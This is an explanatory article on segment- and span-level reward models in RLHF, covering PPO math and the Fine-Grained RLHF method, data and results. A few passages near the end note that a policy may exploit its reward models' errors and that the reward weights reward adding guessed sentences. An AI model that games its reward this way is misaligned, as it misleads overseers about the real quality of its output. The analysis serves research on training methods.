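# Segment-level and span-level reward models in RLHF

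## What does it mean to reward a segment of text?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Usually, people compare complete responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each response gets one score, regardless of its length. Segment-level and span-level reward models instead score parts of a response, such as a single sentence, or a phrase that an annotator marked as false.

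RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. It is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised training on example answers comes first. RLHF then teaches style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while further reinforcement learning uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

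### Generation as a series of token choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For ChatGPT, a token averages three quarters of a word, according to *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that responses in the first years of RLHF ran to about 500 tokens. Training on one such response therefore means adjusting about 500 separate choices.

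Reinforcement learning treats these choices as a decision process. At step $t$ the state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. After each action, the new state is simply the old text with one more token on the end. The process stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The probability of a response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

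$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Even a general judgment of the response therefore changes the model by raising or lowering the terms of this sum, which has one term per token.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions. For InstructGPT, whose recipe most early work followed, OpenAI trained this starting model on about 10,000 example answers. According to Lambert, OpenAI then trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000.

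The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, which produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$ at the last token of the response. Its training data are pairs in which people preferred a chosen response $y_c$ to a rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, and the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

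$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The loss uses only scores for whole responses.

A policy that simply maximized this score would drift toward text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. In the common PPO version, the reward at token $t$ is

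$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed condition equals 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else. So the penalty applies at every token, but the whole-response reward arrives only at the end.

### From a reward to an update

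The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ that RLHF usually sets to 1, so that late rewards count in full. A value model $V(s_t)$ predicts this return from the partial response. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better a token turned out than expected. Policy-gradient methods multiply it into the direction that would make the token more probable:

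$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The simplest estimate of the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$. Most PPO implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which builds the advantage out of one-token surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

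With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, this reduces to the simple estimate, which is noisy because it depends on everything that comes later. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate looks only one token ahead and inherits the value model's errors. A common default is 0.95. An unexpected reward on the last token then counts toward the estimate for a token 100 places earlier with a weight of only about 0.006, so the training signal for the early part of a long response comes mostly from changes in the value model's predictions.

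Proximal policy optimization (PPO) puts a limit on each update. It compares the token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable. Lambert notes that this well-known clipping has no effect in many language-model runs, because they take only a single step per batch of responses.

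Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek, drops the value model, which saves memory. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$ over the group. The KL penalty usually moves from the reward into the loss. Every token of response $i$ gets the same $A_i$. Zhang calls this uniform advantage "a crude approximation", though one that works for shorter outputs.

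### One false sentence, scored three ways

Suppose a user asks for the three most common gases in dry air, and the model answers: "Nitrogen is the most common. Oxygen is second. Carbon dioxide is third." The last sentence is false because argon is third. This example is based on one in Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The numbers below are invented and leave out the KL penalty.

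| Scoring | Nitrogen sentence | Oxygen sentence | Carbon dioxide sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | no reward | no reward | −1 on the last token |
| Segment (here a sentence) | +1 on its last token | +1 on its last token | −1 on its last token |
| Token | a score on every token | a score on every token | a score on every token, with the penalty on "Carbon", on "third" or on both |

Under whole-response scoring, every token in the answer has a return of −1. Without a value model to correct this, the update makes the true statement about nitrogen less probable along with the false one about carbon dioxide. Under segment scoring, the returns are +1 for the first sentence, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. This is better, but the oxygen sentence still has a return of 0 even though it is true, because its return includes the penalty for the false sentence after it. Setting $\lambda$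 below 1 reduces this effect by giving less weight to later temporal-difference errors.

### What one late score leaves out

One argument for scoring pieces of a response is that a single delayed reward raises the variance of the gradient and lowers sample efficiency (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*). *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the reward is large compared with the value model's predictions, nearly all tokens in a response get advantages of the same sign, and the size of the update tends to grow with the length of the response. This depends on the value model, because one that lowered its prediction as soon as "third" appeared would assign the blame to that word without any segment reward.

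Real value models probably do not do this at the start of training. PPO implementations commonly initialize the value model from the reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models on seven base models and measured how often each could pick the better of two responses. Accuracy was 84% to 94% on complete responses. When the models saw only the first half of each response, five of the seven stayed between 48% and 52%, which is chance, and the two largest reached 60%. A value model initialized from a reward model like these took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate.

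In the same work, Nikulkov changed the reward model's training so that its scores were meaningful mid-response, then used it as the value model too. PPO needed fewer computational resources, but the resulting chat model was no better. A judge model preferred it in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%. In that experiment, at least, the ordinary value model's poor initialization did no lasting harm.

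The other argument is that a single score does not show where the error is, so a score of −1 does not identify the third sentence as the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that when a long completion gets one final reward, it remains difficult to know which tokens were responsible. Given enough samples, whole-response training can still locate the error, though slowly, because answers with argon will score higher on average than answers with carbon dioxide. But some information is lost earlier, when people give their judgments. Wu and colleagues point to research in which annotators struggled to compare long outputs that contained a mixture of defects. If one answer has a false date and the other wanders off the subject, a preference between them records neither problem, and more sampling from the policy will not recover that information.

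Both problems get worse as responses get longer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averages around 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems by Zhang's figures, compared with about 500 for an early chat response.

### Why not score every token?

A reward model could score every token separately, but a token often means very little by itself. Yin and colleagues list "Brit", "ce", "cod" and "redd" among the tokens of Meta's Llama 3.1. What such a fragment contributes depends on the tokens after it, which the usual reward model cannot take into account because it processes text from left to right. Whole words have the same problem. Chai and colleagues give the example of "Big Apple", where neither word alone refers to New York. In the answer about gases, a penalty on "Carbon" would punish the beginning of what could have been a correct sentence, since "Carbon dioxide is" could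 have continued with "fourth".

If people have only compared whole responses, dividing their verdict among hundreds of tokens produces token scores with little evidence behind them. For this reason, Nikulkov suggests pooling token signals into sentences or reasoning steps.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. They kept one whole-response reward model and divided its score among sentences, among tokens, or among sentences first and then tokens. In the early and middle part of training, the sentence version reached a higher reward than the token version while departing less from the starting model, and it was more stable when they raised the learning rate. By the end, the token version had overtaken the sentence version, and the combination was ahead of both. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the combination in 54.5% of comparisons with the sentence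 version and preferred the sentence version in 35.4%. The experiment therefore supports sentences as a safer size, at least early in training, but hardly as the best one. It also covers only token scores that come from dividing up a whole-response score, whereas an annotator who knows that "third" is the wrong word has much better grounds for penalizing a single token.

### Segments, spans and the source of their scores

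Segments are consecutive pieces that together make up the whole response, so every token belongs to exactly one. The three sentences about gases are segments. A span is a stretch of text that an annotator or a model singles out, and spans need not cover the response. An annotator marking the error in the answer might underline "Carbon dioxide", or only "third", and leave the rest unmarked. Training then needs a rule for the unmarked text, which could earn zero or a positive reward. Spans are easy to convert into segment labels, because a sentence that contains a marked error can be labeled false. Wu and colleagues do this in their method, Fine-Grained RLHF. Converting segment labels into spans would require finding the error inside the sentence.

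Where a segment's score comes from matters at least as much as how the text is divided. Sometimes a person, a fact-checking program or a stronger language model judges the segment directly. In other methods, including that of Yin and colleagues, a reward model infers segment scores from comparisons of whole responses. Inferred scores are less reliable because different segment scores can have the same average. For example, +1, +1 and 0 have the same average as +3, −2 and +1, so a single comparison of whole responses can't distinguish them. That requires regularities across many comparisons, and if the annotators shared a bias, such as a liking for confident phrasing, the segment scores will reflect it too.

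Direct labels also have drawbacks. Nikulkov argues that human annotation this detailed cannot keep up with the amount of data used in modern training, and that labels from a stronger model are only as good as that model's ability to find the faulty passage. Training only on whether final answers are correct avoids the need for these labels, but may leave a model worse at finding errors. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's model trained this way averaged 44.9 out of 100, while a model trained on labels for individual steps averaged 78.3. The model trained on step labels was also larger, with 72 billion parameters compared with 8 billion, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

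## How do people's error marks become three separate reward models?

In Fine-Grained RLHF, the method of Wu and colleagues, people label errors directly. They read a language model's answer, highlight each error and choose its type. These marks are the training data for three reward models, which score relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. PPO then trains the policy on a weighted sum of the three scores.

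### The questions and answers

Wu and colleagues built their data set, QA-FEEDBACK, from ASQA, an earlier collection of ambiguous factual questions. One example is "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?", which has two correct answers because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden in July of that year. In ASQA, a system is supposed to search Wikipedia for relevant passages. Wu and colleagues supplied suitable passages with each question, so the model only has to write an answer from them. The human-written answers in ASQA average about 65 words.

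QA-FEEDBACK has 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test examples. Wu and colleagues made the starting model by fine-tuning T5-large, a Google model from 2019, on 1,000 of the training questions and their human-written answers. The starting model then wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and people marked the errors in those answers.

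The reward models were therefore trained on mistakes made by the same model that PPO would later train. They may not work well on other models' text, so Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with them. *Bone Soups* (2025), a study of merging models trained on different rewards, used the released reward models to train T5-large on the original task again.

### What the annotators marked

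Annotators saw the question, the passages, the model's answer and the human-written answer. They were instructed to keep each highlighted span as short as possible, limited to a single piece of information, and to give it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. They also copied the earlier text for each repetition and entered the number of the contradicting passage sentence for each inconsistency. Common-sense statements did not need support from the passages.

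If a span had several faults, the annotator used the label that came first in that list. A statement that was both irrelevant and false was labeled only as irrelevant, so annotators didn't have to check whether it was true.

Wu and colleagues then merged the five labels into two categories. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence became the relevance category, because annotators can detect them without consulting the passages. Inconsistent and unverifiable statements became the factuality category. Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%. The true share of false statements must be somewhat higher, because the labeling rule doesn't count those in irrelevant text.

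Annotators could not highlight missing information in an answer, so they listed the passage sentences that contained it. They found information missing from 75% of the answers. Of the sentences they listed, 31% contained part of the actual answer, 42% important background and 27% minor background. Finally, the annotators corrected the model's answer with as few edits as possible.

The instructions counted background information as relevant only if the human-written answer also used it. The relevance labels therefore depend partly on a text that the reward model never receives, which causes problems later. Wu and colleagues explain that they showed annotators the human-written answer only to make the comparison with supervised training fair, and that marking errors shouldn't normally require one.

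### Time and pay

Wu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and selected 15 of them after reviewing about 70 submissions to a five-question test. They paid $1.50 per question, plus $0.30 if there were three or more passages to read. A question took about 6 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for writing an answer from scratch. Pay averaged $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour.

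The same workers also gave ordinary preferences, which Wu and colleagues needed for a whole-response baseline. For each question, the workers compared four answers in six pairs, which also took about 6 minutes. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. That is true per question, but in about six minutes a worker either marks and corrects one answer or makes six comparisons among four answers.

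A newer experiment better separates the time spent reading from the time spent marking. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers from a Llama model. The comparison alone took 419 seconds. When annotators also highlighted the spans they liked or disliked in both answers and gave reasons, the total was 455 seconds, or 9% more. Most of the time evidently goes into reading the answers carefully, and marking them afterwards adds little. But annotators in both experiments had the source text, and checking facts without it would probably take much longer.

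### Why the labels cover segments

To measure agreement, Wu and colleagues had two workers mark each of 300 examples. The workers seldom chose the same span boundaries, even where both had found a mistake, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they agreed that a given piece of text contained an error. For relevance, the workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, which are sentences split at commas and semicolons. They agreed on 92% of sentences for factual errors, and in 85% of cases on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues used these results to choose the segment sizes, which were sub-sentences for relevance, sentences for factuality and the whole response for completeness.

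The percentages include agreement by luck. Two workers who marked errors at random, at the rate errors occur in the data, would agree about 50% of the time on relevance, 57% on factuality and 63% on completeness. The factuality figure is probably too low because it comes from training labels that leave out many irrelevant sentences. Actual agreement was well above all three levels.

Later work has also found that people rarely agree on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues call the agreement in their data negligible. They add that the annotators may not have disagreed, because they weren't asked to mark every fault and might have accepted each other's marks. This explanation fits QA-FEEDBACK less well, because its instructions asked for all errors. In translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.36 between the error spans from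 different rounds of human annotation, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

Wu and colleagues left open whether a language model such as GPT-4 could mark the errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human annotators on three tasks, including detecting translation errors. The models agreed only moderately with the humans, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. In the 2026 translation study, the overlap between four language models and the human annotators ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, a little below the overlap between the humans. Machine annotation might therefore be much cheaper, but the span boundaries would be no more reliable, so there would still be good reason to convert spans into segment labels.

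### The relevance and factuality models

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a language model designed for long inputs. It is an encoder, so it doesn't generate text and, unlike the usual reward model, can use the words on both sides of any position.

The relevance model's input is the question followed by the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. The passages are left out because relevance is not supposed to depend on them. At each separator, a small classification layer on top of the encoder outputs the probabilities of "has error" and "no error" for the sub-sentence that follows. To create the training labels, Wu and colleagues discarded relevance spans of fewer than five words, most of which carried little information or came from overly strict workers. They then labeled a sub-sentence "has error" if any remaining relevance span overlapped it, which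 gave 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

The factuality model works in the same way on whole sentences, and its input includes the passages. Its training labels have a gap, however. If a sentence contains a relevance error and no marked factual error, nobody has checked the irrelevant part, so the label "no error" could be wrong. Wu and colleagues leave such sentences out of the loss. For both models, the loss on one answer is

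$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\phi(g_j \mid x, y, j)$$

where $g_j$ is the correct label of segment $j$ and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the model assigns to that label. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for every sub-sentence in the relevance model. In the factuality model it is 0 for sentences with only a relevance error and 1 for all others. This leaves 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without. During PPO there is no mask, and the factuality model scores every sentence, including irrelevant ones of a kind that its training mostly skipped.

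Each classifier's reward is +1 if it predicts "no error" for a segment and −1 if it predicts "has error". This discards the classifier's confidence, so a segment with a 51% probability of error gets the same penalty as one with 99%.

### The completeness model

Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on pairs of answers, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to output a single number for each whole answer. A yes-or-no label would have done little to distinguish better answers from worse ones, because 75% were incomplete. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that people judge whole texts more reliably by comparing them.

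No person compared these pairs. Wu and colleagues generated the comparisons from the annotators' corrected answers:

1. Split the corrected answer into sub-sentences and match each one to the passage sentence whose wording is closest. Call the resulting set of passage sentences $S$.
2. Sample four new answers to the same question from the starting model, and match each of them to passage sentences in the same way, which gives a set $S'$ for each answer.
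3. Score each answer by the share of $S$ that it covers, $|S' \cap S| / |S|$.
4. Pair up the four answers, prefer the one with the higher score, and drop ties.

Suppose the corrected answer draws on passage sentences 1, 4 and 7. A longer answer that uses sentences 1, 4 and 9 scores 2/3, while one that uses only sentence 1 scores 1/3. Sentence 9 is unnecessary, but including it doesn't lower the score, because the score measures only how much of the required material is present. The completeness model therefore conflicts directly with the relevance model.

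The matching works because the starting model mostly copies from the passages. Wu and colleagues checked 50 matches by hand and found more than 90% correct. Matching would be less reliable with a policy that paraphrased more. Each question has four answers, which form six pairs, for a total of about 17,100 pairs across all questions. Removing ties left 6,821 pairs.

### How accurate are the reward models?

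Wu and colleagues tested the reward models on the development set. The last column below shows the accuracy of a simple guess, which is always the more common label in the training data for the classifiers and a coin toss for the pairs.

| Reward model | What it has to decide | Accuracy | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | whether a sub-sentence has an error | 69.6% | 52% |
| Factuality | whether a sentence has an error | 77.8% | 68% |
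| Completeness | which of two answers covers more | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | which of two answers a person preferred | 57.2% | 50% |

The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but about two thirds of its training sentences have no factual errors, so it beats always guessing the more common label by only about 10 points. The relevance model beats such guessing by about 17. Factuality also started from a higher accuracy in a later experiment with the same data. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for different lengths of time, some for only a few steps. Their least accurate factuality model was still right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for their least accurate relevance model.

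The comparison between 70.9% and 57.2% matters most for the argument that detailed feedback makes better reward models. Wu and colleagues see it as support for the view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of fault. They may well be right, since CH-Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement when people chose between two long answers. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, because the preference model had 14,981 training pairs, more than twice as many as the completeness model.

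But the two tests also differ in how their pairs were labeled and filtered. The completeness labels come from a fixed formula, based on overlap with the passages, that a model can learn to imitate. The formula also removed about 60% of the possible pairs as ties. The preference labels come from people who weighed every kind of fault, and ties removed only about one pair in eight, so many close calls remained. A fair test would ask people which of two answers was more complete.

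Wu and colleagues also examined 20 mistakes by each of the two classifiers. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes concerned background information. It sometimes rejected background that the annotators had accepted, and sometimes accepted closely related material that they had marked as irrelevant. It rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. The definition of relevance probably explains some of these mistakes, because the annotators could check whether the human-written answer used a piece of background and the model could not.

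The factuality model often went wrong on sentences that summarized or rephrased the passages instead of copying them. If it rejects true paraphrases, PPO will push the policy toward copying. The model did better on the errors that matter most, those in direct answers to the question. These made up more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked, and the model caught more than 80% of them. They were usually an invented detail or the wrong name from a passage.

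It is unclear how much a reward model's accuracy matters for the policy. In the 2024 experiment, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained T5 policies with many versions of each reward model, and moderately accurate versions produced the best policies. However, the results were scored only by other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, and not by people. Many of the versions tested were also moderately accurate, so one of them could have produced the best policy by luck.

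### Adding the rewards together

Each reward goes on the last token of its segment, which is only one of several possible places. With $k$ standing for relevance, factuality or completeness, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of segments for reward model $k$, $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The KL penalty is the same as in ordinary RLHF. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for relevance and completeness, and chose 0.3 for both because all three rewards then increased during training.

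The classifiers output only +1 or −1, but the completeness score can be any number, so it needs rescaling. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen and colleagues follow the settings of Wu and colleagues and list a mean of −0.4468 and a standard deviation of 8.3012 for this score. Presumably the code subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, a typical completeness score would outweigh everything else. *Bone Soups* describes the completeness reward as +1 or −1 too, which doesn't match the original method.

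Suppose the model answers the question about Canada with "Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920. Arthur Meighen followed him, serving without a break until 1926." The passages show that Meighen was out of office from December 1921 to June 1926, so the second sentence is false. Suppose also that the completeness model outputs 3.7. Rescaling gives $(3.7 + 0.4468)/8.3012 \approx 0.5$, and multiplying by the weight reduces this to 0.15. If all three reward models judge correctly, the rewards before the KL penalty are as follows.

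| Text | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| Arthur Meighen followed him, | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| serving without a break until 1926. | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The total is 1.05. All other tokens get only the KL penalty, for which Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. If the last token of the first sentence is 20% more probable under the policy than under the starting model, the penalty is $0.3 \times \log 1.2 \approx 0.05$, which lowers that token's reward from 0.80 to about 0.75.

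The false sentence still earns 0.1 from relevance and factuality together, because it contains two relevant sub-sentences worth 0.3 each and only one factual error worth −0.5. A true sentence of the same form would earn 1.1, but adding the false one earns slightly more than stopping after the first sentence, even before the completeness reward. Relevance also has more influence than its weight suggests, because each sub-sentence gets its own relevance reward and the average answer in the training data has more than five sub-sentences.

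With these weights, guessing can raise the expected reward. If a relevant sentence without commas has a probability $p$ of passing the factuality check, its expected reward is $0.3 + 0.5(2p - 1) = p - 0.2$, so adding it raises the total on average when $p$ is above 20%. Lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 would raise that threshold to 30%.

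## What did Fine-Grained RLHF achieve in detoxification and question answering?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested their method on detoxification and question answering. Detoxification means training a model to continue a prompt without insults, threats or other abusive language. An existing program scores the toxicity, so this task needs no error annotations and mainly tests the timing of the reward. The question answering task used the three reward models from QA-FEEDBACK. The policies were GPT-2 large and T5-large, which have fewer than a billion parameters each and were small even in 2023.

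### Rewarding the change in toxicity

The detoxification prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence-length web extracts that often lead GPT-2 to write something offensive. GPT-2 large continued each prompt for up to 48 tokens, enough for two or three sentences. Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human judgments, provided the scores, which range from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

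For the whole-response baseline, the reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. For the segment version, Wu and colleagues ran Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the change. If $P_j$ is the score of the first $j$ sentences, sentence $j$ earns

$$R_j = P_{j-1} - P_j$$

When these rewards are added up over a response of $L$ sentences, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

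$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} R_j = (P_0 - P_1) + (P_1 - P_2) + \dots + (P_{L-1} - P_L) = P_0 - P_L$$

A sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping. The whole-response reward is $1 - P_L$, so the two totals differ only by $1 - P_0$. This is a constant, because $P_0$ is the score before the model has written anything. Here is an invented example in which $P_0$ is 0 and the second of three sentences is an insult:

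| Sentence | Score so far | Segment reward | Whole-response reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless | 0.10 | −0.10 | |
| 2, insult | 0.70 | −0.60 | |
| 3, harmless | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the KL penalty or discounting, every token in this response has a return of 0.50 under the whole-response reward. Under the segment reward, the returns are −0.50 for the first sentence, −0.40 for the insult and +0.20 for the last sentence. The insult still lowers the return for the first sentence but no longer lowers it for the last.

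The difference between the two rewards would not matter if the value model were perfect. Within sentence $j$, the two returns differ by $1 - P_{j-1}$, which depends only on sentences that are already finished. A perfect value model would include that amount in its prediction, so the one-token surprises $\delta_t$ would be the same under both rewards, and PPO would make the same updates. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of reward change potential-based shaping and use it because it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Any benefit of the segment reward must therefore come from correcting for an imperfect value model. In this experiment, the value model started from the smallest GPT-2 because a larger one would not fit in memory.

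### Less toxicity with the same scorer

Wu and colleagues measured toxicity by sampling four continuations of each test prompt, taking the highest Perspective score of the four, and averaging those scores over all prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when another language model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text well. The table also includes GeDi and DExperts, two earlier methods that steer a model's word choices during generation.

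| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The whole-response reward reduced toxicity by about a third, and the sentence reward reduced it by more than half. The sentence reward barely reduced fluency, and the variety of word combinations stayed about the same as in the original model. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sentence reward is a stronger signal because it shows where the toxic content is.

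The two runs differed in their settings as well as in timing. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both rewards and picked those that gave similar perplexity. These were a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the whole-response reward, and $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the sentence reward. They found that a stronger KL penalty lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so with equal penalties the gap in toxicity would probably have been smaller and the gap in perplexity larger. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the sentence reward removed more toxicity for a given loss of fluency.

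The difference in $\lambda$ makes sense given when the rewards arrive. Over 48 tokens, a reward at the end reaches the first token with a weight of 0.62 if $\lambda$ is 0.99, but only 0.09 if it is 0.95. Sentence rewards arrive sooner, so the lower $\lambda$ reduces their weight less.

Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, and nobody checked the outputs by hand. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from abusive text that Perspective doesn't detect. This could have happened in both PPO runs, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison. The sentence-level reward also takes more compute, because Perspective has to run once per sentence.

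### What people thought of the answers

The question-answering experiment compared four versions of T5-large. The starting model was trained on 1,000 human-written answers, and a fully supervised model was trained on all 3,853. The other two came from training the starting model further with PPO, one with the whole-response preference reward and one with the three fine-grained rewards. The workers who had labeled the training data also marked errors in the models' answers to 200 test questions. Wu and colleagues then calculated the share of sub-sentences with each kind of error. They left irrelevant text out of the factual error rate because nobody had checked it for factual errors.

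Fine-Grained RLHF had the lowest rate of factual errors, lower even than that of the fully supervised model. Preference RLHF also made far fewer factual errors than the starting model. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence were harder to reduce. Preference RLHF made more of these errors than the starting model and Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer, but Wu and colleagues report "little or no improvement" overall in this category.

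The question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 shows the pattern. The starting model's answer had Arthur Meighen in office "from 1920 to 1926", which is false. Both PPO models gave the correct dates for his two terms. The preference RLHF model then added an unrequested sentence about his years as party leader, while the Fine-Grained RLHF model's answer ended after the dates.

For completeness, the workers compared answers in pairs:

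| Fine-Grained RLHF against | More complete | Tie | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Fully supervised model | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference RLHF | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

Most pairs were ties. The percentages correspond to 39 wins and 19 losses against preference RLHF, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the two models were equally good. The lead over the fully supervised model, 44 wins to 34 losses, could easily be due to chance.

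The workers also judged which answer was better overall. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and preference RLHF in 24.5%, with ties in the other 45%. That is 61 wins to 49, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in nearly 30% of such tests, so the experiment does not establish that people prefer the fine-grained model's answers. Still, Fine-Grained RLHF did at least as well in this comparison, even though preference RLHF was trained on exactly this kind of judgment. The reward model for preference RLHF was weak, though, and a better one might have changed the result.

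Unlike the detoxification experiment, the question-answering experiment changed several things at once. The fine-grained run used different human labels, three reward models instead of one, rewards in the middle of the answer, and different values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. A third PPO run that added up the same three rewards and gave the total at the last token would have shown how much the placement of rewards matters. Without that run, the advantage in factual accuracy could come mostly from better labels.

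### Scores from the training reward models

Wu and colleagues also scored the answers to all 948 test questions automatically. The relevance and factuality columns below give the share of segments in which the reward model detected no errors, and completeness is the average output of the third reward model. ROUGE measures overlap in wording with the human-written answer.

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
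|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fully supervised | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The scores in the first three columns come from the same reward models that trained the fine-grained policy. The policy could have learned to exploit those models' errors, so its scores are probably too high. Preference RLHF never trained on these reward models, so its gain in factuality, from 74.9% to 78.1%, is more trustworthy than the larger gain in the row below. The policies rank in the same order on factuality when humans mark the errors, so the fine-grained improvement is very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

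The relevance score did not change, with about half of all sub-sentences failing the relevance check both before and after PPO. The +1 and −1 rewards therefore nearly cancel, so an average sub-sentence receives less than 0.01 for relevance after weighting, while an average sentence receives about 0.32 for factuality.

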